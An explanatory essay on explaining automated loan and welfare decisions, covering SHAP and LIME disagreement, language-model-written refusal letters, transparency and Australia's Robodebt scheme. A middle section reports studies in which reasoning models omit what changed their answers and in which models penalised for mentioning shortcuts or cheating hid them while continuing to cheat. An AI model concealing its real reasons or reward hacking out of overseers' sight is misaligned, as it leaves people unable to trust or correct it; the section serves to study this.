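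The other change is useful in two situations. If the missed payment is an error in her credit record, she can have it corrected, and 30% is then the figure she needs. If it is genuine, it will stop counting after a year, and a year in the same job with no new missed payments would let her pass with debt payments of up to 33%. Waiting is more realistic than halving her payments now, but a search that treats her application as fixed in time would not find this option.

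A search of a loan applicant's own figures can't show that she would have passed at the old cutoff of 500 unless the lender also includes its own choices, such as the cutoff, in the search.

Counterfactuals are useful for complex models because staff can test them by running the model on the altered application. Staff should also try nearby values, because a complex model might approve an applicant with debt payments of 22.5% but refuse the same applicant at 20%, which could not happen under the lender's rule.

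### Why explanation methods disagree

LIME, another widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports the formula's weights.

If LIME left the lender's figures in their original units, it would recover the rule's own weights: 30 points for a missed payment, 4 for a percentage point of debt and 1 for a month in the job. Ranking the factors by these weights would put the missed payment first, whereas SHAP puts debt first. Both results are correct, because LIME measures how much one more unit of each factor would change the score, while SHAP measures how much the applicant's actual figures changed it compared with someone else's.

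Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then applied six methods to several kinds of model. The methods disagreed more about a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each, than about a set of criminal defendants with seven. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, practitioners either chose between conflicting explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

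More recent credit data show the same problem. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them quite differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Both methods would have given some support to a letter that listed several factors in no particular order, but if the letter named one main reason, that reason might have depended on which software the lender had installed.

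The choice of model can change the reasons too. Thackshanaramana B compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, mostly agreed on the rankings, while tree-based and linear models often didn't. In one example, both models rated a defendant high-risk, but one relied mainly on prior convictions and the other on age.

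Both explanations could be faithful to their own models. But this finding shows that when a team picks a type of model for its accuracy, it may also determine the reasons given to someone who applies months later. The process log should therefore record whether the team compared the reasons that equally accurate models would give.

Later work has explained much of the disagreement without removing it. Sarpong and Commey point out that many conflicts arise because methods use different comparisons or different ideas of what it means for a feature to be absent. They suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output, then comparing their assumptions, and then measuring the error from sampling. A conflict is a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. They also cite a proof that no method can have every property people might reasonably want.

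*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. On the German loan data, TreeSHAP, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP showed similar patterns for the loan's length, its amount and the status of the applicant's current account. This agreement is useful evidence, but the two SHAP methods estimate the same quantity and could easily share an error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would make the reasons in a lender's letters more consistent but wouldn't show that they are correct.

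Testing a method on a model whose workings are known is more convincing. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a benchmark of such tests. The lender's rule would make a good test, because any method that claims to calculate Shapley values for the score must return 80, 30 and 20 when the comparison is the typical approved applicant. Developers can manipulate some explanation methods, so an outsider should check explanations of a disputed model.

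An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead the applicant. Pratama and Tseng's system relied heavily on a "loan grade", an internal rating that already reflects earlier defaults. A record of earlier default therefore ranked sixteenth out of 17 features. An applicant who learned only that her grade was poor wouldn't know that an old default had contributed to it. To tell her, the lender would have to trace the grade back to the facts that produced it.

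### Reasons written by a language model

Few applicants could use a list of contributions, so lenders may be tempted to have a language model turn it into a letter. Pratama and Tseng tried this and checked one result closely. The applicant, aged 34, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% probability of default, mainly because of the size of the loan.

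The language model received the four most important contributions, some other details about the applicant and an instruction to describe how the factors changed the risk. Its text was fluent but mostly wrong. It listed the applicant's age, income and business plans as raising the risk, although all three had slightly lowered it, and it left out the size of the loan. Three of the four statements the researchers could check reversed the direction of the effect. The researchers suspect the language model relied on general beliefs about credit, such as that business ventures are risky, instead of the numbers it had been given.

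This is one case with a small, old language model, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current model would make such mistakes. But the instructions followed common recommendations and still didn't prevent the errors. The researchers propose checking automatically that the text names only factors from the list, gives each the right direction and includes the most important one. If a draft fails, the lender sends a standard template instead.

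For the loan applicant, a draft that gave her age as a reason would fail the first check, one that listed low debts in her favor would fail the second, and one that omitted debt would fail the third. A draft that read "mainly your short time in your job, and also your debts" would pass all three checks but give the wrong main reason, so the lender should also check the order. Since there are only three factors, the lender may as well use the template every time.

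The problem is more serious when the language model makes the decision itself. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, like an agent's reasoning traces, may leave out what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning includes what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. They found a mention of using the hint in only 25% of those cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, the reasoning would have looked complete to a reader but left out what had changed the answer.

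Both models are now old, but training can produce the same problem in newer ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

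In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in 2025, when a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

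If a lender trained a language model to stop mentioning applicants' neighbourhoods, the model might still use them to make decisions. The letters explaining its decisions would look fairer even though the decisions had not changed.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing on such tasks. A model can easily refuse a loan application without writing out any steps, so this finding gives little assurance that its written reasoning for a refusal is reliable.

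The lender can test for hidden influences by altering the application instead of reading the reasoning. It could take 200 applications, change only the postcode and run each version several times, because a language model may answer differently on each run. If refusals rise with certain postcodes and the written reasons never mention postcode, the reasons are unfaithful. The test can only find influences that the lender thought to check.

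### What the lender can truthfully tell the applicant

An organisation that can't fully explain a model can still accurately report which data went in, what came out, what happened when staff changed an input and what any human reviewer considered.

| How the decision was made | What the lender can tell the applicant | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| By a rule that people can read | The points for each factor, the comparison used and the changes that would reach the pass mark | Presenting one ranking of the factors as the only correct one |
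| By a complex model with a post-hoc explanation | The data used, the factors on which several methods agree, and a change that staff have tested on the model | Exact shares, or an order of importance that the methods dispute |
| By a language model | The data used, how the result changed in repeated tests, and the reasons of any person who reviewed it | Presenting the text the model wrote as the cause of the decision |

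For a complex model, the lender might write: "Your debt payments were among the main factors. We ran your application again with payments of 20% of your income, and the system approved it." Both sentences can be true even if SHAP and LIME disagree about whether debt came first or third. But a US lender has to give its principal reasons, so it sometimes has to resolve such disagreements. If it can't tell which factors were the main ones, it has a strong reason to use a simpler model.

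A lender can use a language model only to extract figures from payslips and credit records, and still make the decision with the scoring rule. Staff can check the figures, and the explanation of the score would remain exact.

### Monitoring explanations over time

Explanations can get worse while the model's accuracy stays the same. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes tracking the share of decisions for which no available method produces a good enough explanation. Half of an explanation's quality score depends on how much of the prediction the leading features account for, 30% on how well SHAP and LIME agree on the features' order of importance, and 20% on whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time.

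Pathak applied the measure to a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. On the day auditors arrived, 23% of its decisions fell below the required standard, but the rate was 62% among the riskiest decisions, those on transactions above $10,000. An overall rate can hide such differences, which is a good reason to report refusals separately from approvals.

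Pathak also reports that the failure was predictable six months ahead, because the share had risen steadily by 0.8 percentage points a week. These figures are inconsistent, since at that rate the share would have grown by about 42 points in a year, far beyond the 23% it reached. Tracking the trend still makes sense, but this case is weak evidence that a straight line can predict when an organisation will fail an audit.

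A deeper weakness of the measure is that none of its three parts tests whether an explanation is true. Two methods can agree month after month on a factor that had little effect. The lender should therefore also test explanations against the model's behaviour. Each month it could sample refusal letters, change the figure that each letter names as the main reason, and rerun the model. If the result barely changes, the letter named the wrong reason. The lender could also rerun the model with each counterfactual in the sample to check whether the suggested change would lead to approval.

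These tests should also be run after any change to the model, the pass mark or the explanation software. Suppose the lender raised its pass mark to 600 but kept comparing refused applicants with a typical borrower from before the change, who spent 40% of income on debt, had 50 months in the job and had missed no payments. That borrower scores 590 and would now be refused. The arithmetic in the letters would still be correct, but they would compare one refused applicant with another. Recording the typical borrower's figures and their date in the event log, next to the model version, would let an auditor notice the problem.

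## Whether either kind of transparency justifies a decision

Tests like these can confirm that the lender's letters state what determined each refusal, but they can't show that the refusals were right. Leslie treats that as a separate task, outcome justification. A lender or a government also has to show that its decisions were lawful. Anyone could follow the calculation used in Australia's Robodebt scheme, yet it was unlawful.

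### Income averaging in the Robodebt scheme

People on Australian benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight. From 2015, the government used an automated system to look for people who had reported too little. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the average with the amount the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government demanded part of the benefit back unless the person sent evidence that the report was correct.

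Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is $13,000, so averaging attributes $500 to every fortnight, and she appears to have hidden $6,500 while on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, an income of $500 would have reduced her benefit by $200 a fortnight. The government would therefore demand $2,600 that she does not owe.

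The average is also too low for the fortnights when she worked, but that error doesn't help her, because she wasn't receiving benefits then. The method therefore gets her income wrong in all 26 fortnights, even though its yearly total is exactly right.

A second woman might have earned $500 in every fortnight of the year and reported nothing during the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Her tax record would also show $13,000, but she would in fact owe $2,600. The government couldn't tell the two women apart using tax records alone. It needed payslips, bank statements or an employer's records.

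An expert who reported to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that many people lack regular full-time work, and that averaging would probably misstate their earnings. It was particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Deanna Amato challenged the method in court. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government had calculated that she owed $2,754, sent letters to her old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply and seized her tax refund. In November 2019, shortly before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure were all unlawful, The Canberra Times reported.

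By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The cost to the government had passed $2.4 billion by June 2026, after several class actions (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

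A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted by the legal magazine LSJ. She concluded that averaging did not calculate income the way social security law required, that its results were often inaccurate, and that the demands had caused suffering to people and their families.

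She also found that officials had hidden the problem. Legal advice from 2014 had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle to it. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave a false account of why the earlier advice no longer applied, and the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people Holmes had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled another department's staff as they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

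A debt notice could have accurately explained the calculation in one sentence: "We divided your yearly income by 26, and the result was more than you reported." That would have been outcome transparency, and it might have helped some people see the mistake, but it wouldn't have made the debt lawful.

The lesson for process transparency is more mixed. An honest record would have contained the 2014 advice, which would have given any reader good reason to stop the scheme. But if nobody had asked for legal advice, the record could have contained every approval, test and signature required by the department's own rules, and the debts would still have been unlawful.

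### What the lender would have to show

To justify refusing the applicant, the lender has to defend the pass mark of 600 and the rule that produced her 510.

The lender could start with its repayment records. Suppose that 18 of every 100 borrowers who scored between 500 and 599 failed to repay, and that the lender earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £600 on each failed one. For every 100 of these loans, it earned £8,200 and lost £10,800. That is a reason to raise the pass mark, although doing so means refusing 82 people who would have repaid to avoid 18 who wouldn't.

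A closer look at the same records could weaken the case for a pass mark of 600. Suppose half of these borrowers scored 550 or more, and only 10 in 100 of that half failed to repay. The lender made £3,000 on every 100 loans to them. In the lower half, 26 in 100 failed to repay, and the lender lost £8,200 on every 100 loans. A pass mark of 550 would have prevented those losses. The lender would then have trouble justifying its refusal of someone who scored 580, but on this evidence it could still defend refusing the applicant who scored 510. Both would have received accurate letters giving the same pass mark.

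Profit is also only part of what justifies a decision. Leslie's criteria are ethical permissibility, fairness and safety, and a team can draw on separate records for each, such as the impact assessment for ethical permissibility and a self-assessment of accuracy, reliability, security and robustness for safety. Under fairness, the lender would have to defend giving points for time in a job, which puts parents returning to work at a disadvantage. If most of those parents are women, the points might amount to unlawful indirect discrimination in some countries unless the lender had a good enough reason for them. Evidence that long-serving employees repay more reliably would help the lender. Someone would still have to judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the effect on parents, and defend that judgement, because neither this evidence nor any log or explanation method can settle the question.

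### Whether a well-documented process is enough

An organisation might hope to avoid defending its decisions one by one. Its argument would go like this:

1. A decision is justified if it comes from a lawful, fair and reliable procedure that the organisation applies consistently.
2. A complete process record shows that the procedure is lawful, fair and reliable.
3. The event log shows that the organisation followed the procedure in this case.
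4. The decision is therefore justified, and nobody has to defend it separately.

Most people accept a criminal verdict because the trial was fair, while knowing that fair trials sometimes convict the innocent. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) apply a similar idea to algorithms, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. They argue that a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, and that a decision is justified if it comes from such a procedure, consistently applied. This argument has practical appeal for a lender with thousands of applicants.

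Buijsman argues that a record of development steps cannot show that a procedure is reliable. Developers do not write a machine-learning model's decision rule by hand, so nobody can work out from their steps how the model will behave. A team may take every sensible precaution and still build a bad model. He therefore objects to Amsterdam's register entry on holiday rentals, which could equally describe a model with 60% or 99% accuracy. He also points to the hundreds of machine-learning tools for diagnosing covid that failed.

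Steps towards fairness and understanding are just as hard to judge without knowing their results. Buijsman cites a simulation by Liu and colleagues (2018) in which a credit model approved loans for two groups at equal rates. More members of the poorer group received loans they couldn't afford and defaulted, which could widen the financial gap between the groups. The lender could truthfully report "we ensured equal approval rates" without revealing the defaults. An organisation may also report that it gives staff SHAP values, but the studies he cites found that these only marginally improved people's ability to predict a model's outputs or make correct decisions.

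One could reply to Buijsman that test results belong in the process record. Leslie's process log includes the results of testing and monitoring, and the ICO classifies accuracy and fairness figures as process-based information. If they do belong there, Buijsman has shown that the Amsterdam entry is incomplete, and his objection would not apply to a full record.

The reply is sound, but the argument now depends mainly on the results. A record of exemplary steps would justify nothing if the results were poor. The results also depend on what the team chose to test. If Robodebt's developers had tested only whether the software divided yearly incomes by 26 correctly, it could have passed every time. They needed to compare the debts it calculated with what people had earned in each fortnight.

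Even a good test doesn't show whether a particular decision is right. If a procedure is right 98 times in 100, it still wrongs the other two people, however carefully the organisation documented its work. Criminal courts deal with this by allowing appeals. The argument from process therefore also needs the premise that the organisation has a working way to find and correct its mistakes.

### Buijsman's value-based transparency

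Buijsman proposes that organisations publish which values they tried to build into a system and how far they succeeded. He wants this to cover the model, the staff who use it and the ways people can contest its results. Depending on how careful they are, loan officers can correct a model's mistakes or introduce their own, so figures for the model alone may not describe a lender's decisions accurately. He thinks model cards fall short because they report only on the model.

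The proposal has five parts. For the value of contestability, the lender's published account could look like this.

| Part | What the lender could publish |
|---|---|
| The values it identified | Contestability, along with accuracy, fairness and privacy |
| What it takes the value to mean | An applicant can get a mistake corrected quickly and at no cost |
| A requirement that others can check | A different officer answers every request for review within 14 days |
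| Performance, including over time | Officers met the time limit in 92% of cases this quarter and 88% last quarter |
| Conflicts between values, and the choice it made | Checking every document again would catch more mistakes but take longer, so officers recheck only the figures that the applicant disputes |

For human oversight, Buijsman suggests counting how many of the system's mistakes staff correct and how many correct results they wrongly overrule. Both numbers matter because an officer who approved every appeal would correct all the wrongful refusals but also give loans to people who couldn't repay them.

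The strength of this scheme is that an organisation has to publish its definitions, so others can challenge them. If the department running Robodebt had listed accuracy as a value, it would have had to define it. If it had defined accuracy as "agreement with yearly tax data", a welfare lawyer could have pointed out that the law required income to be assessed fortnightly. If it had chosen "the benefit each person was entitled to", it would have had to check a sample of debts against payslips, and the failures would have appeared in its own figures.

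Buijsman's proposal has two limits. The organisation chooses which values to list and may leave out one it would rather not measure, although Buijsman expects auditors and journalists to notice. The proposal also deliberately does not cover individual decisions, so the applicant could read the lender's entire table and still not know whether the lender was right to refuse her.

### Whether explaining each decision is enough

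The opposite view is that an organisation needs no elaborate record of its process if it explains every decision properly:

1. An organisation owes the justification of a decision to the person affected.
2. A faithful explanation gives her the facts and the rule that produced the decision.
3. With these, she can recognise a wrong figure or a bad reason and challenge it.
4. A decision that survives this opportunity for challenge is justified.

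There are good arguments for this. The person affected knows her own circumstances better than any auditor and has the strongest motive to find a mistake. Courts have long tested official decisions by examining the reasons given for them.

The argument fails when the fault lies in how the organisation treats people relative to one another. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that someone who checks only her own decision can't examine a property such as non-discrimination, which exists only across many people. She is also unlikely to report a departure from the rules in her favour. Suppose a loan officer waives the 30-point penalty for a friend who scored 580. The friend passes with 610 and has no reason to complain, and other applicants can't learn of the waiver from their own letters.

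A parent who has just returned to work, spends 30% of her income on debt and has missed no payments would score 580. The lender would correctly tell her in its letter that she needed 600 and had been in her job for less than a month. All its letters could be accurate even if the lender refused 60% of returning parents and 30% of everyone else.

The lender could add a fairness check to each explanation, such as whether a man with the same figures would have received the same result. He would also score 580, because the formula doesn't use gender. The check finds direct discrimination but misses a rule that affects one group more because of its members' circumstances.

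A better reply is that people can pool their explanations. An advice charity that collected 200 refusal letters might notice how many came from returning parents. This does happen, and it is a good reason to put the actual figures in the letters. But the charity would see only people who came for help, and it couldn't calculate a refusal rate without knowing how many parents the lender had approved. The lender has all the records and can calculate the rate in an afternoon. Kroll and colleagues add that even experts who pool their efforts have no guarantee of finding unfairness or special treatment.

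The other weakness of explanation is that it leaves recipients to challenge decisions themselves. Robodebt took this to an extreme by expecting people to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, which could mean finding payslips several years old. Amato couldn't dispute a debt she hadn't heard about. If 1,000 people receive a wrong demand and 50 challenge it successfully, the other 950 demands have "survived the opportunity for challenge" but are still wrong.

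Defenders of explanation can answer that people need more help with challenges. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, ample opportunity to dispute a debt before it goes to collectors, and attention to the funding of legal aid and community legal centres. These measures would lead more people to challenge decisions, but they wouldn't reach everybody, and some people would still pay a debt they didn't owe because paying was less trouble.

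A successful challenge helps other people only if it changes how the organisation treats them. Australia's administrative tribunal rejected Robodebt's income averaging in numerous decisions, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped the person who had brought the case but didn't change how the scheme treated others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions with important legal conclusions and creating a system to alert senior officials to such cases.

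### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll and colleagues propose a way to detect some unequal treatment without making an organisation publish its rules. The organisation would instead prove procedural regularity, meaning that it fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently. In their view, publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Few people can read it, experts overlook mistakes in it, and reading it can't show that the organisation used that code in a particular case.

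Their main tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a document in a sealed envelope. Other people can't see what is inside, and the organisation can't change it after handing the envelope over. A common way to make one is to hash the document together with a long random number, as in a hash chain, and publish the result. The random number is the opening key. Anyone who later receives the key and the document can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the published hash.

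The lender could use commitments like this:

1. On 5 March, when the head of lending approves the pass mark of 600, the lender publishes commitment A, which contains the full scoring rule and the new mark.
2. On 12 March, when it refuses the applicant, it makes commitment B, which contains her figures, and commitment C, which contains the result.
3. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the figures in B produces the result in C.

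A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires at lunch who want the richer one to pay. They can find out which of them is richer without either disclosing a fortune. In the lender's case, the proof would show that the sealed rule leads to a refusal without revealing that the rule deducts 4 points for each percentage point of debt payments.

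Every applicant's proof would refer to the same commitment A. If an officer waived a friend's penalty, the lender couldn't produce a valid proof for that loan, because applying the rule to the friend's true figures gives a refusal. A colleague who got a loan in early March would have a proof that referred to an older commitment, so the applicant could at least discover that the lender had changed something in between. If the dispute went to court, the judge could order the lender to reveal the committed rule and would know that nobody had rewritten it for the case.

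The method can also cover decisions that involve chance. The US government runs an annual lottery for 50,000 immigration visas, and an official who controlled the computer could run the draw repeatedly until a favoured applicant won. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program derive all its random choices from one recorded starting number, which would combine contributions from several parties, including the applicants, so that officials couldn't control it. Anyone with access to the records could then repeat the draw exactly.

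Some proofs can show more than consistency. An organisation could prove, for example, that a person's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been different. However, proofs about complex models may require a lot of computation. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describe a system that lets auditors run such checks on a trained model, and they say that reducing the computation and supporting models beyond logistic regression remain future work. The amount of computation doesn't matter much for the lender's rule, because the rule is simple.

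The proof doesn't show that the applicant's figures are true. If 45% is a mistake, the lender has proved only that it applied its rule correctly to the mistake. The proof also doesn't explain the refusal, because she would learn that some fixed rule led to it but not that her debts were the main reason. And a lender can apply a bad rule correctly every time. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and they treat whether a rule is good policy as a separate question.

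Robodebt would have done well on a test of regularity. The government could have sealed the averaging formula in 2015 and later proved that it had used the same formula for each of the more than 400,000 people, dividing their income by 26. Even with a valid proof, every debt that rested on averaging alone would still have been unlawful.

### From seeing a fault to correcting it

All these proposals depend on somebody acting on what they reveal. In *Seeing without Knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal for governing algorithms, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) argue that seeing inside a system doesn't amount to understanding it, and that understanding it doesn't give anyone the power to change it. If an organisation can carry on after its faults become public, disclosure may achieve little beyond making people cynical. Transparency can also shift responsibility onto individuals,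 who are supposed to find the information, interpret it and act on it.

Robodebt supports much of this. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly attacking averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The government paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, then resumed it and continued to raise debts on averaging alone until November 2019. The critics could see the fault but couldn't stop the scheme. Cabinet could have stopped it before it began, but officials had left averaging out of the proposal.

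That last fact also counts against taking the critique too far. More transparency towards Cabinet in 2015 or the Ombudsman in 2017 might well have ended the scheme years earlier, because both had authority that a person with a debt notice lacked. Someone who eventually learned how the government had calculated her debt brought the court case that forced the concession. Information was useful when it reached someone who could act on it, which is a reason to decide who that will be before publishing anything.

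Human review can give a recipient some of that power if the reviewer can change the result. The legal test of meaningful human involvement mostly concerns who made the original decision. A review comes afterwards, and the reviewer can consider facts that the rule leaves out. If half of the applicant's debt payments went to a car loan that was about to end, a reviewer with authority to depart from the scoring rule could approve the new loan for that reason, whereas a more detailed explanation of the 510 would not have changed the result.

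A reviewer who may only confirm that staff applied the rule correctly adds very little. In Robodebt, such a reviewer would have divided by 26 again and reached the same figure. A useful reviewer must also be free to ask whether the rule suits the case and whether it is lawful, and must have somewhere to report an unlawful rule. The organisation should also suspend the consequences of the decision during the review. The Royal Commission recommended that the government not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it.

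Reviewers also need to pass on what they learn. If five applicants in a month win their reviews because a loan was about to end, the lender should change the rule and reconsider the people it has already refused for the same reason. Front-line staff often notice such patterns first, and the Royal Commission wanted better ways for them to report problems and a duty on managers to review and respond. It also recommended that the government consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, since a department may not want to hear that its own scheme is at fault.

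It is disputed whether reforms of this kind go far enough. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reformed system protects individual rights better and shows promise against systemic harm, though this is untested. He thinks it does little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. The inquiry's account of officials eager to find savings for ministers gives some support to that view. Even a good appeals process depends on an organisation being willing to admit its mistakes, and Robodebt's officials made efforts to avoid doing so.

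Review is also limited because it usually reaches only people who ask for it. The lender can address this by having an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody has challenged. If the lender refuses 2,000 people a year and the reviewer would change 5 decisions in a sample of 100, the lender has probably refused about 100 people wrongly and can start looking for the other 95.
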